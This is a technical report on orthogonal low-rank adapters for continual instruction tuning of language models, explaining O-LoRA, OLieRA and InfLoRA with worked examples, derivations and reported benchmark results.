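# Orthogonal low-rank adapters for continual instruction tuning of language models

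## Sequential instruction tuning and why models forget

Orthogonal low-rank adapters are a method for continual learning, the branch of machine learning in which a model learns one task after another. They limit the damage that training a language model on a new task does to what it learned earlier. For each task, the trainer adds a small set of weights and keeps their directions at right angles to those used for earlier tasks. *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced O-LoRA, the best-known version for language models. *InfLoRA* (Liang and Li, 2024) introduced a closely related method for image classifiers.

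### Instruction tuning, all at once and in sequence

A language model that has only been pretrained continues text. Instruction tuning trains it further on tasks phrased as requests and paired with correct answers, such as "Is the sentiment of this movie review positive or negative?" followed by a review. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) wrote ten instruction templates for each of 62 public datasets and trained a 137-billion-parameter model on the whole collection. They tested the resulting model, FLAN, on types of task they had held out of training. Without worked examples in the prompt, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. When they removed the instructions from the training data and kept only inputs and outputs, scores on held-out tasks fell substantially, so the instructions themselves contributed to the gain.

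FLAN's training drew at random from all the datasets together, and every stretch of training therefore pulled the weights towards all the tasks. Continual instruction tuning, as *CITB* (2023) defines it, drops that convenience. Tasks 1 to T arrive in order, and the model should keep learning new ones without losing the old. The goal is still a high value of

Σₖ Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ log p(y | x), summed over the examples (x, y) of every task k,

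but while training on task t the trainer can see only the data of task t. The loss at that point contains no term for tasks 1 to t − 1, and gradient descent will move any weight that helps the current task, whatever else depended on it. The resulting collapse on earlier tasks has carried the name catastrophic forgetting since the late 1980s.

Replay is the obvious remedy and works well. It mixes some old examples into the new training data. In *TRACE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained chat models on eight tasks in sequence. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, ordinary fine-tuning of all weights gave a final average score of 48.7, and scores on earlier tasks had fallen by an average of 8.3 points since the model learned them. Replaying 10% of the historical data raised the final average to 55.5, and scores on earlier tasks ended slightly higher than when the model first learned them.

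Developers often can't reuse old training data. The old examples may contain personal or proprietary text that nobody is allowed to keep. People who download an open model may also lack the data because its developer may never have released it or the training recipe, a situation that *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) calls "data-oblivious". Even with all the data, retraining from scratch is too expensive to do often, as the survey *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) notes. These obstacles are common but not universal. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes training that started from Nemotron 3 Super, whose post-training data is public, and replayed part of that data along with examples the model generated itself. O-LoRA addresses the strict case, with no old data during training and no label at the time of use to tell the model which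 task an input belongs to.

### LoRA: a small addition to a frozen matrix

Most of a transformer's weights sit in linear layers. Such a layer takes an input vector h of length d_in and multiplies it by a matrix W with d_out rows and d_in columns. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed as a cheap way to fine-tune, leaves W frozen and learns an addition to it:

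W + ΔW = W + BA.

Here A has r rows and d_in columns, B has d_out rows and r columns, and the rank r is far smaller than either dimension. The layer's output becomes Wh + BAh. (Implementations also multiply the second term by a constant, which one can fold into B.)

For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16,777,216 parameters. At rank 8, A and B each have 8 × 4096 = 32,768 parameters. Together they have 65,536, or 1/256 (about 0.4%) of the full matrix. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so the adapter has no effect at first. After training, adding BA to W lets the model run at its original speed.

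Each row of A is a direction in the input space, and Ah is a list of r dot products, one per row, that measure how much of each direction h contains. The change to the output is the sum of B's r columns, weighted by these numbers. A is therefore the reading matrix and B the writing matrix. *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (2024) argues that training B is crucial, while a random, untrained A is often good enough because B can learn to use whatever features A extracts. The O-LoRA and InfLoRA papers swap the letters and write the product as AB, but this report always uses A for the reading matrix and B for the writing matrix.

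### What a new adapter does to an old input

Suppose a model has learned task 1, and the trainer then adds an adapter BA for task 2 to a layer with weight matrix W. For an input h that reached this layer during task 1, the adapter changes the output from Wh to Wh + BAh. If every row of A is orthogonal to h, then Ah = 0 and the output doesn't change, however large B is.

For example, suppose inputs have three coordinates, all task-1 inputs have zero in the third, and A is the single row (0, 0, 1). The old input (2, 1, 0) gives Ah = 0, so the adapter does not change its output, and task 2 can use the third coordinate without affecting task 1. If an old input were instead (2, 1, 0.1), Ah would be 0.1, and the adapter would add a tenth of B's column to its output.

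The protection comes from A, which maps the old inputs to zero. Making the columns of B orthogonal to those of earlier adapters gives no comparable guarantee, because the old output still changes, only in a new direction. However, if the old inputs span all d_in dimensions, the only A that maps them all to zero is A = 0, and an adapter with A = 0 cannot learn anything. Practical methods therefore protect only the leading directions of the old inputs, called their input subspace, and accept that components in the remaining directions may still change the old output.

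A transformer has many layers, and this is where the leakage matters. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, splits the change in a layer's response to an old example into two parts. With h and W as they were, and h′ and W′ as they are after further training,

W′h′ − Wh = (W′ − W)h + W′(h′ − h).

The first part is the BAh of the argument above. The second part arises because earlier layers have changed, so the old example reaches this layer as a different vector. If Ah were exactly zero for every old input at every adapted layer, each layer would receive its old inputs unchanged, and the second part would vanish too. When protection is only approximate, each layer introduces a small error that carries through to later layers. Wu measured how far representations move under ordinary LoRA, without orthogonality, in a 48-layer model trained on seven tasks. With a new adapter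 trained for each task and merged into the weights, the representations of general mathematics inputs shifted by 64% relative to their original size, and those of code inputs by 35%. Both figures were higher when one adapter was trained throughout.

Some forgetting may occur outside these layers. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) locates much of it in the output embeddings, the vectors that turn a final representation into scores for each word piece, specifically those for word pieces that rarely occur in the new data. This explanation applies more to full fine-tuning than to O-LoRA, because O-LoRA freezes the output embeddings and adds adapters only to the query and value matrices of the attention layers.

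### The same idea in terms of gradients

The older route to orthogonality starts from the loss. Let L_old be the loss on an earlier task as a function of all the trainable weights θ, and let Δ be a small step taken for the new task. Then

L_old(θ + Δ) ≈ L_old(θ) + ∇L_old(θ) · Δ.

If Δ is orthogonal to the old task's gradient, the last term is zero and the old loss does not change to first order. It can still change through terms that grow with the square of the step.

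*Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019; usually cited as 2020) turned this into an algorithm. Once a model has learned a task well, the gradient of that task's loss is close to zero and gives little information about which directions matter, so the method stores gradients of the model's outputs instead. For each of a sample of old examples, it stores the direction in weight space that would most change the score of the correct class. It makes the stored vectors mutually orthogonal, then subtracts from each new gradient its component along every one of them. The resulting update is still a descent direction for the new task, unless it is zero. On five versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with the pixels shuffled differently, accuracy on the first version after training on all five in sequence was 79.5%, compared with 60.6% for plain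 gradient descent and 93.2% for training on all five jointly. Large learning rates hurt performance because the stored gradients describe the network only near the weights it had when it finished the old task.

Orthogonal gradient descent requires too much storage for language models. Farajtabar and colleagues kept 200 gradients per task for a network of roughly 90,000 weights, or about 18 million numbers. Each gradient has one number per trainable weight, so for full fine-tuning of a model with 7 billion parameters, 200 gradients contain 1.4 trillion numbers. At two bytes each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, and every new task adds the same amount. Wang and colleagues give this as their reason for seeking a more compact substitute for the old gradients in O-LoRA.

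If δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to a linear layer's output, then by the chain rule the gradient with respect to the weights W is δhᵀ, and each of its rows is a multiple of the input h. The gradient over a batch is a sum of these matrices, so its rows are combinations of the batch's inputs. Every gradient that a task can produce in this layer therefore has rows in the span of that task's inputs. To keep an update orthogonal to the gradients of earlier tasks, it is enough to make its rows orthogonal to those tasks' inputs, which have only 4096 entries each, compared with 16.8 million for each gradient.

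Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, built their method on this fact. After each task, they pass a sample of its data through the network and collect the vectors that enter each layer. They then use a singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for most of the vectors' size, up to a threshold such as 95% or 99%. They store those directions in a matrix M and no longer need the examples. During later tasks, every gradient G becomes G − GMMᵀ, which removes the part that lies in the protected subspace. The number of directions in M can't exceed the layer's input dimension, so for a 4096 × 4096 layer the memory is at most the size of the weight matrix, regardless of the number of tasks. On ten shuffled-digit tasks, the method used about 400 times less memory than Orthogonal Gradient Descent and reached 93.9% average accuracy,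 compared with 82.6% for Orthogonal Gradient Descent.

This projection imposes the same constraint as the condition Ah = 0, because if no update has a component along h, the accumulated change ΔW satisfies ΔWh = 0. Both also restrict what the model can learn next. After five dissimilar image datasets, 78% of the gradient space was already off limits, and Saha and colleagues acknowledge that a full memory leaves no room for new learning. A lower threshold preserves more plasticity, the ability to learn the next task, but allows more interference. O-LoRA and InfLoRA apply the idea to adapters. O-LoRA treats the old adapters as a record of the directions that earlier tasks used, while InfLoRA chooses A from the inputs before training starts.

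The gradient argument is weaker than the linear-layer argument because it holds only for small steps. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested a first-order account of LoRA fine-tuning on models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. It predicted the effects of small weight changes almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998. But five preregistered predictions about which facts a whole training run would erase all failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any for which they had checked the account. A first-order derivation alone is therefore not enough to defend an orthogonal method, because real fine-tuning moves the weights beyond the range it relies on. The linear-layer argument does not have this problem, since BAh = 0 holds for a B of any size, but it is vulnerable to drift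 in h.

### Three things a model can lose

"Forgetting" covers different kinds of loss. A model trained on a sequence of tasks may get worse at the earlier ones. It may also lose general ability and instruction following that it had before the sequence began, or safety behaviour such as refusing to help with a crime.

The TRACE experiments were among the first to measure loss of performance on earlier tasks and loss of general ability separately, by comparing each chat model after the eight tasks with the same model before them. Llama-2-Chat 13B fell from 28.8% to 2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Ability in other languages mostly rose. Training a single LoRA adapter throughout the sequence reduced performance on earlier tasks far more than full fine-tuning did (by 45.7 points against 8.3 for Llama-2-7B-Chat), but full fine-tuning reduced general ability more. Both losses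 are worth reporting because they can rank the same two methods in opposite orders. These models are from 2023, and the effects may differ in size in current ones.

Lower scores do not always mean lost knowledge. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites earlier findings that a different prompt, or brief training on a few old examples, can restore a capability that seemed gone. For example, a model that has been trained for thousands of steps to answer with a single letter may still be able to solve a mathematics problem, but score poorly because it answers with a letter.

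Safety behaviour can erode even when every new task is harmless. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code completion, German summarization and science questions, in all six possible orders. In every order, both models complied with more harmful requests after training than before, and much of the variation depended on which task came last. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour brought compliance below its starting level and barely changed the task scores, but the models also refused more harmless requests, to a degree that varied with the model and the test. Neither the loss of safety nor the extra refusals could be detected from the task scores alone.

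For an orthogonal adapter, the three losses differ in whether the trainer had the relevant data. The trainer had the data of the earlier tasks and could record which directions those tasks used before deleting it. The data behind general ability and safety training usually stayed with the model's developer, so nobody has recorded those directions unless the trainer makes a separate effort to estimate them. An adapter can therefore satisfy Ah = 0 for every input of every earlier task and still change how the model does arithmetic or answers a request for help making a weapon.

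## Training a new adapter with an orthogonality penalty: O-LoRA

O-LoRA is LoRA fine-tuning with an extra loss term that grows as the new adapter's directions overlap more with those of earlier adapters. Wang and colleagues published it in October 2023 and tested it on T5 and LLaMA-7B, which are now several generations old.

### The procedure

When task t arrives, the trainer works through these steps:

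1. Write every example in one fixed format: a definition of the task, the permitted answers ("options"), the input text and the correct answer. For news articles the definition is "What is the topic of the following paragraph? Choose one from the option."
2. Freeze the pretrained weights and all earlier adapters. The earlier adapters stay switched on, so the new one trains on top of them.
3. Add a new adapter of rank r to the query and value matrices of the attention layers, with a random reading matrix A and a writing matrix B of zeros.
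4. Train A and B on the new task's data with the loss below.
5. Add the product BA into the weights.

With the penalty on the reading matrices, the loss for task t is

L = −Σ log p(y | x) + λ₁ Σᵢ Σⱼₖ [(AᵢAₜᵀ)ⱼₖ]²,

where i runs over the earlier tasks. Each entry of AᵢAₜᵀ is the dot product of one row of an old reading matrix with one row of the new one. If every entry is zero, the new adapter reads only directions at right angles to those that the old adapters read. The first task has no penalty because there are no earlier adapters. (The paper prints the log-likelihood and the penalty with the same sign. Maximizing that expression would reward overlap, so the version above flips the first sign.)

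For example, suppose a layer has four input coordinates and the rank is 2. The old matrix A₁ has rows (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), and the new matrix A₂ has rows (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0, 1). Of the four dot products between old and new rows, two are zero and the others are 0.6 and 0.1. The penalty is 0.6² + 0.1² = 0.37, so with λ₁ = 0.5 it adds 0.185 to the loss. Its gradient pushes the 0.6 towards zero six times as hard as the 0.1. The gradient is zero for the 0.8 and the 1, because both old rows are zero in those coordinates. If both overlaps reached zero, the new adapter would output zero for any input made up only of the first two coordinates.

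Although the merged model needs no task labels, training requires task boundaries because each task gets its own adapter. The trainer must also keep a copy of every old reading matrix to compute the next penalty, since these matrices cannot be recovered from the merged weights. The storage is modest because at low rank each reading matrix is far smaller than the weight matrix it adapts, but it grows with every task, as Das Biswas, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *ELLA*.

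For T5-large, Wang and colleagues trained for one epoch per task with a constant learning rate of 0.001, a batch size of 64, dropout of 0.1 and no weight decay. They set λ₁ to 0.5 for all three task orders of their four-task benchmark. Their appendix also lists a second weight, λ₂, which is missing from their description of the method. It is zero for the four-task sequences and ranges from 0 to 0.5 for the 15-task ones. A later reimplementation, also called *O-LoRA*, has one weight for the orthogonality term and another for "L2 regularization loss", so λ₂ probably penalizes large adapter weights, though this evidence is weak because other people wrote the reimplementation.

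### Input side or output side

The loss above also differs from the paper in which directions it separates. Wang and colleagues write the adapter as AB and require AᵢᵀAₜ = 0, which is BᵢᵀBₜ = 0 in the notation used here. Their formula therefore separates the adapters' output directions, while the loss above separates their input directions.

Later papers differ on which side they place O-LoRA's constraint. *ELLA* and *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning* (Cao and Wu, 2025) keep it on the output side. *CoDe-LoRA* (Liu, Fang and He, 2026) and *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) put it on the input side. Differences in notation add to the confusion. *Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (2025) has BᵢᵀBₜ in its formula, which suggests the output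 side, but its B is the factor whose rows span the input directions.

The released code applies the penalty to the input side. Wang, Su and Ma (2026), who followed the official implementation in *Bilinear Optimization Divergence*, report that it differs from the O-LoRA paper in two ways. It penalizes the reading matrix A, and it sums the absolute values of the overlaps instead of their squares. According to the instructions in the official repository, *O-LoRA*, its scripts reproduce the three four-task orders, so the published scores for those orders most likely came from this version of the penalty.

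The change of norm affects how strongly training reduces small overlaps. In the example above, the sum of absolute values is 0.7, while the sum of squares is 0.37. With absolute values, the penalty's gradient pushes the 0.1 and the 0.6 towards zero with equal strength. With squares, the gradient shrinks along with the overlap, so the penalty tends to leave a small remainder. Neither penalty guarantees that an overlap reaches zero, because the task loss may push it in the opposite direction.

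The choice of which factor to constrain, A or B, matters more, although the gradient argument applies equally to both. When the old update BᵢAᵢ and the new update BₜAₜ are flattened into vectors, their dot product is the trace of (BᵢᵀBₜ)(AₜAᵢᵀ), which is zero if either bracketed product is zero. So if the old update is a fair substitute for the old task's gradient, either constraint makes the new update orthogonal to that gradient, as Orthogonal Gradient Descent requires.

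The input-side and output-side constraints have different effects on inputs from an old task. The input-side constraint leaves the layer's output unchanged for any old input h in the span of the old adapter's reading directions. The output-side constraint only keeps the change BₜAₜh orthogonal to the directions in which the old adapter wrote. If the old adapter wrote to the first output coordinate and the new one writes to the second, an old output might move from (3, 1) to (3, 5). The old adapter's contribution to the first coordinate is unchanged, but the next layer receives a different vector. An output-side constraint would be enough if later layers depended only on the old adapter's output directions for the old task, but nothing in the method ensures this.

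### Does an old adapter record what the old task used?

If the rows of a new adapter's reading matrix are exactly orthogonal to those of the old reading matrices, the new adapter adds nothing to the layer's output for inputs in the span of the old rows. This protects an old task only if its inputs lie in that span. Wang and colleagues assume something close to this when they use an old adapter in place of its task's gradients.

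The way LoRA trains gives a reason to doubt this. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's weights. *SDS-LoRA* (2026) gives the changes in one step of plain gradient descent as −ηsBᵀG for A and −ηsGAᵀ for B, where η is the learning rate and s is a constant. B starts at zero, so the first step does not change A. Once B has grown, the changes to A are combinations of the rows of G, which are combinations of the task's inputs. The trained reading matrix A is therefore its random starting value plus a learned part that reflects the task.

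B has no random part, and under plain gradient descent it consists entirely of combinations of the gradients at the layer's output. This holds less exactly for optimizers such as Adam, which rescale each entry separately. The output-side formula in the paper therefore uses the matrix that reflects the old task more cleanly, but it protects that task less. The code uses the matrix that reflects the old task less cleanly and protects it more.

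How much the random part matters depends on how far A moves during training. A random subspace of r dimensions contains, on average, a fraction r/d_in of the squared length of any given vector, which is 0.2% at rank 8 with 4096 inputs. If an old reading matrix had stayed at its random initialization, keeping the new one orthogonal to it would protect almost nothing that the old task used. In the four-coordinate example, suppose that task 1's inputs also have a large third coordinate that A₁ did not learn to read. Even if training reduced both overlaps to zero, the old input (1, 0, 2, 0) would still give a reading of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 in the new adapter.

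Wang and colleagues report three checks, none of which measures the angle between an old adapter and the old gradients. In the first, they trained on a new task with λ₁ = 0.5 and with λ₁ = 0. Both runs froze the old adapters, so they differed only in the penalty, and the loss on samples from earlier tasks rose less with it. The second check, on T5-base, compared the hidden states of old samples before and after training on a new task. The penalty reduced the drift, and the upper layers drifted more than the lower ones. This is good evidence that the penalty is useful, but any term that restrains a new adapter could have a similar effect, even if it uses no information about the old task.

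The third check varied the rank. On the four-task benchmark, T5-base averaged 73.0 at rank 2, 73.3 at rank 4, 73.1 at rank 8 and 74.2 at rank 16. These scores show that two directions per matrix are nearly enough to learn these classification tasks. Wang and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that the model's gradient space has few dimensions. But an adapter can learn a task from two directions while the task's inputs occupy many more, and a new adapter can disturb the old task through any of them.

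More direct evidence on the assumption comes from O'Neill and colleagues (2026), who taught a Qwen3 model 20 invented facts in sequence, with a new rank-16 adapter for each. They measured the overlap between the reading subspaces of different adapters on a scale from 0 (orthogonal) to 1 (identical). The mean was 0.0076 without the penalty and 0.0029 with it. On the usual measure, the average squared cosine between two random 16-dimensional subspaces of this model's 2560-dimensional input space would be 16/2560, or about 0.0063. The adapters trained without the penalty were therefore almost as far apart as random ones, as one would expect if A stays close to its initial value. The penalty reduced the overlap as intended, but there was little to remove.

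Liu and colleagues found rather more overlap on the four-task benchmark with rank-10 adapters. Without the penalty, 5.1% to 5.6% of each update's squared size lay in the subspace that earlier adapters read. With λ = 0.5, the share fell to 0.5% to 0.6%. Both studies measured distance from old adapters rather than from old inputs.

Wang, Su and Ma trained Qwen3-8B on DBpedia, where the task is to sort encyclopedia entries into categories, and stored between 4 and 20 leading input directions for each adapted layer. They then trained a second adapter on Amazon reviews with O-LoRA's penalty and computed how much of its weight change acted on the stored directions. The share was 7.72%, as a ratio of sizes, not squared sizes. An adapter that acted on random directions in this model's 4096-dimensional input space would score between √(4/4096) = 3.1% and √(20/4096) = 7.0%. They had no run without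 the penalty for comparison, but the figure is no evidence that O-LoRA kept the new adapter away from old inputs better than chance would. The share is small, but it falls on the directions along which old inputs are largest.

They also tested the effect of A's random initialization. Before training each new adapter, they removed the stored old-input directions from its initial A, which does not alter the model because B is still zero. On one order of the four-task benchmark, this cut O-LoRA's forgetting by more than half, from 2.74 to 1.21 points, and raised average performance from 79.8 to 80.8 (means over three random seeds). Removing the same directions from A's gradients as well reduced forgetting to 0.36. The tasks are easy and the sequence is short, but the effect of initialization fits the algebra. When A keeps much of its initial value, that value largely determines which old inputs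 the adapter will disturb.

### Rescaling the adapter changes the penalty

The penalty depends only on A, but the model's behaviour depends on the product BA. Dividing every entry of A by 10 and multiplying every entry of B by 10 therefore lowers the penalty without changing the model. In the example, the overlaps fall from 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.06 and 0.01, which reduces the penalty from 0.37 to 0.0037. The absolute-value version in the released code falls from 0.7 to 0.07. An output-side penalty has the same weakness, since shrinking B and enlarging A by the same factor lowers it without changing the model.

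This is one instance of a general ambiguity in LoRA. *Making LoRA Identifiable* (2026) explains that inserting any invertible r × r matrix and its inverse between the two factors leaves their product unchanged. Many pairs of A and B therefore describe the same update, but O-LoRA's penalty assigns them different values. One can write any update with an A so small that the penalty is negligible, so the penalty doesn't rule out any update. It can only influence which one gradient descent finds in a limited number of steps.

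The penalty does have some effect in practice. For a row a of the new matrix, the gradient of the squared penalty is 2 Σ (a · aᵢ)aᵢ, summed over the old rows aᵢ. This vector lies in the old subspace, so following it downhill removes the overlapping part of a and doesn't shrink the rest. O'Neill and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both corrected for scale and still found that overlap fell. But a low penalty doesn't prove separation, so it is safer to monitor the overlap between normalized subspaces or the effect of the product BA on old inputs.

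Several changes to the loss would close the loophole. An L2 term on both factors, if that is what λ₂ controls, would penalize lopsided scaling. If A and B both have size 1, the tenfold rescaling raises the sum of their squared sizes from 2 to 100.01. But λ₂ was zero in the four-task experiments. *Making LoRA Identifiable* instead keeps the rows of A orthogonal to one another and of unit length throughout training, so they cannot shrink. *ELLA* applies its penalty to the product BA. It multiplies the new update entry by entry with the sum of all past updates, then squares the results and adds them up. Rescaling the factors does not change this penalty, but it measures whether two tasks change the same individual weights, not whether they read the same directions.

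### Choosing λ

The same λ₁ also imposes a stronger penalty if A's random initial values are larger, if the rank is higher (each old adapter contributes r² overlaps per matrix), or if there are more earlier tasks. On the last task of a 15-task sequence, the penalty sums over 14 old adapters. A value that works for one model and task sequence therefore may not work for another.

For the 15-task sequences, Wang and colleagues varied the weight λ₁ by both task and task order. In one order, they set it to 0.5 for the first 11 tasks and to 5 for the last four (DBpedia, AG News, MultiRC and Yahoo Answers). In another order, they used 0.5 for those same four tasks and 0.02 for MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The largest value was thus 250 times the smallest. They also varied λ₂, which for WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, was 0.1 in the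 first order and 0.3 in the second. The appendix lists the values without a rule for choosing them.

Someone who fine-tunes a model as tasks arrive can't tune the weights this way. The right weight for the third task depends partly on what the fourth to fifteenth tasks will need, and by the time those tasks arrive, the third adapter is frozen. The trainer also can't test a candidate weight on old tasks, because O-LoRA's setting assumes that their data are gone. The long-sequence scores therefore show what O-LoRA can do with well-chosen weights and may overstate how well it would work in practice. This objection applies less to the four-task results, which used λ₁ = 0.5 throughout. Wang, Su and Ma also used 0.5 for every task when they ran O-LoRA on Qwen3-8B, and a fixed value like this is the realistic way to evaluate the method.

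### OLieRA: multiplying the weights

Cao and Wu kept the idea of an orthogonality penalty and changed how the adapter acts on the weights. Their method, OLieRA, replaces W + BA with

W ⊙ exp(BA),

where ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and exp also applies to each entry separately. An entry of 0.1 in BA raises the corresponding weight by about 10%, whatever its size. A weight of 2 becomes 2.21 and a weight of 0.01 becomes 0.011, whereas ordinary LoRA would turn them into 2.1 and 0.11. Large weights thus change most in absolute terms, small ones stay small and no weight changes sign. Cao and Wu argue that addition distorts the structure of pretrained weights and that multiplication preserves it. The name comes from their treatment of matrices without zero entries as a Lie group, a smooth space whose elements one can multiply and invert. They concede that it is unclear how far this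 describes real structure in language models.

To save computation, they replace the exponential with the first terms of its Taylor series. The simplest version is W + W ⊙ (BA). An adapter of this form can change the model's behaviour on every old input even if its reading matrix A maps them all to zero, so it loses the protection that makes input-side orthogonality attractive. Suppose one row of W is (1, 2), the matching row of BA is (1, −1) and the old input is (1, 1). An ordinary adapter would add 1 − 1 = 0 to the output, while the multiplicative one adds (1 × 1) + (2 × −1) = −1.

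The penalty is different as well. It applies to the whole multiplicative factor and adds up the sizes of the matrices exp(BᵢAᵢ) exp(BⱼAⱼ)ᵀ for pairs of tasks. Every entry of an exponential is positive, so every entry of such a product is positive too, and the penalty can never reach zero. With the simplest approximation, each factor becomes a matrix of ones plus a small update. If u is a row of one update and v a row of the other, the corresponding entry of the product is

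d_in + Σu + Σv + u · v,

where Σu and Σv are the sums of the entries of u and v. Only the last term measures overlap, and for small updates it is the smallest. Taken as printed, the penalty mostly rewards updates whose entries add up to a negative number, which means updates that shrink weights. That is a long way from keeping tasks in separate subspaces, although rescaling A and B against each other has no effect on it.

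With T5-large, OLieRA nevertheless averaged 79.6 on the four-task benchmark and 72.6 on the 15-task one, each about three to four points above the published O-LoRA score. When Cao and Wu went back to adding BA but kept the orthogonality constraint, the four-task average dropped to 77.2, so most of the gain came from multiplication. The comparison with O-LoRA is not quite even, because Cao and Wu trained OLieRA for two epochs per task, while their O-LoRA scores are identical to those in the 2023 paper, for which Wang and colleagues trained for one.

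OLieRA does not appear to work by avoiding interference. Cao and Wu used Fisher information to estimate how sensitive the old task was to each weight. They then multiplied the square of each weight's change during the new task by that sensitivity and summed the results. In the three four-task orders, the totals were 1.04, 1.43 and 3.92 for OLieRA, compared with 0.12, 0.09 and 0.42 for O-LoRA. OLieRA changed sensitive weights far more and still finished with higher accuracy. Cao and Wu take this as a sign that tasks share knowledge through those weights. It could also mean that the measure, which treats each weight separately and holds only for small changes, predicts forgetting poorly. Cao and Wu tuned the penalty coefficient by task in two of the 15-task orders and used 1.1 throughout the third, and they list this dependence on order as a limitation of the method.

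## Fixing the adapter's input directions before training: InfLoRA

Before training on a new task, InfLoRA computes a reading matrix A that is orthogonal to the leading directions of the inputs from earlier tasks. It then freezes A and trains only the writing matrix B. It has no orthogonality penalty, so there is no λ to tune. Liang and Li published the method in April 2024 for image classifiers.

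This design avoids several of O-LoRA's weaknesses. Because A is frozen, it cannot drift towards old directions when that would lower the task loss, and rescaling A and B against each other no longer has any benefit. InfLoRA also records the directions of the old inputs, as Gradient Projection Memory does, so it does not rely on old adapters to capture the directions their tasks used.

### Choosing the reading matrix

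For each adapted layer, the trainer keeps a matrix M whose columns are orthonormal directions that cover most of the earlier tasks' inputs. When a new task arrives, the trainer does the following:

1. Run the new task's examples through the current model and collect the vectors that enter the layer as the columns of a matrix H.
2. Remove the part of each vector that lies in the stored subspace: Ĥ = H − MMᵀH. For the first task M is empty, so Ĥ = H.
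3. Compute the singular value decomposition of Ĥ and take the r input directions with the largest singular values as the rows of A.
4. Set B to zero, freeze A and all older weights, and train B on the new task.
5. Add BA into the weights and update M with the new task's inputs.

Step 2 protects the old tasks, and step 3 helps the adapter learn the new one. The top r singular directions capture as much of what remains of the new inputs as any r directions can, so the adapter gets the strongest signal available in the permitted space.

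InfLoRA's merged model, like O-LoRA's, needs no task identity at inference, but training requires task boundaries. InfLoRA also needs a representative sample of the new task before training starts, so it cannot learn from a stream whose later examples are not yet available.

### Why it is enough to train B

Liang and Li prove that training B with A fixed is equivalent to fine-tuning the full matrix W within the span of A's rows. The proof starts from the gradient with respect to W, G = δhᵀ, where h is an input and δ is an output gradient. A step of full fine-tuning with learning rate η therefore changes W by −ηG.

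The adapter contributes B(Ah) to the output. The gradient with respect to B is therefore

δ(Ah)ᵀ = δhᵀAᵀ = GAᵀ.

One step changes B by −ηGAᵀ, which changes the product BA by

−ηGAᵀA.

This is the full fine-tuning step multiplied by AᵀA. Because the rows of A are orthonormal, multiplying by AᵀA projects each row of G onto the span of A's rows. For example, if A is the single row (0, 0, 1), AᵀA is a 3 × 3 matrix with a 1 in the bottom right corner and zeros elsewhere, so the step keeps only the third column of G. The same holds for a batch because its gradient is a sum of such terms.

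The equivalence is exact for a step of plain gradient descent. Liang and Li trained with Adam, which rescales each entry of B separately, so their steps were not exact projections of the steps Adam would have taken on W. This doesn't weaken the protection of old tasks, which depends only on A. The proposition is more informative about plasticity, because it implies that the adapter can learn from a new task what full fine-tuning could learn using only r input directions per layer.

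### An example that separates InfLoRA from O-LoRA

Suppose a layer has three input coordinates, task 1 included the inputs (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0), and the task-1 adapter learned the input direction (1, 0, 0). A task-2 adapter with input direction (0, 1, 0) has an O-LoRA penalty of zero, because the dot product of the two directions is zero. But the old inputs have nonzero second coordinates, so the new adapter still changes the layer's output for them. For (2, 1, 0), the dot product of the input with the new direction is 1, so the adapter adds B's full column to the old output.

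InfLoRA stores the directions of the old inputs. The two old inputs span the plane of all vectors whose third coordinate is zero, which leaves (0, 0, 1) as the only permitted direction. Both old inputs have a component of zero in that direction, so the new adapter does not change their outputs.

This may make task 2 harder to learn. Suppose task 2 includes the inputs (0, 3, 1) and (0, −3, 1), which require different answers. Once step 2 has removed the stored part, both become (0, 0, 1). The adapter reads 1 from each and adds the same vector to both outputs, so it cannot learn to distinguish them in this layer. An O-LoRA adapter could distinguish them by reading the second coordinate, but that would harm task 1.

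O-LoRA can also penalize harmless directions. If (2, 1, 0) were the only old input, InfLoRA would also allow the direction (1, −2, 0)/√5, because the direction's dot product with that input is (2 − 2)/√5 = 0. O-LoRA penalizes this direction because it overlaps with (1, 0, 0).

### How the stored subspace grows

Step 5 follows the rule of Gradient Projection Memory that M must cover at least a share ε of the inputs' squared size. The trainer measures how much of the new task's inputs M already covers, then adds the largest remaining directions until the covered share reaches ε. For example, if the squared sizes total 100, M already covers 90, and ε is 0.97, the new directions must cover at least 7 more. A task whose inputs resemble those of earlier tasks may add few directions or none.

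Saha and colleagues counted the directions that each task added. In their ten shuffled-digit tasks, the network's first layer had 784 inputs. The first task added 81 directions to that layer's memory and the tenth added 31, and all ten together added 543. The next layer had only 100 inputs, and the first six tasks filled its memory, adding 60, 22, 11, 4, 2 and 1 directions. That layer could not change after that, so the network had to learn the last four tasks in its other layers. Growth stayed roughly steady when they split CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, into ten tasks, where a layer with 2048 inputs gained between 93 and 113 directions per task. However, they raised ε from 0.970 to 0.997 over that sequence, which makes later tasks add more directions.

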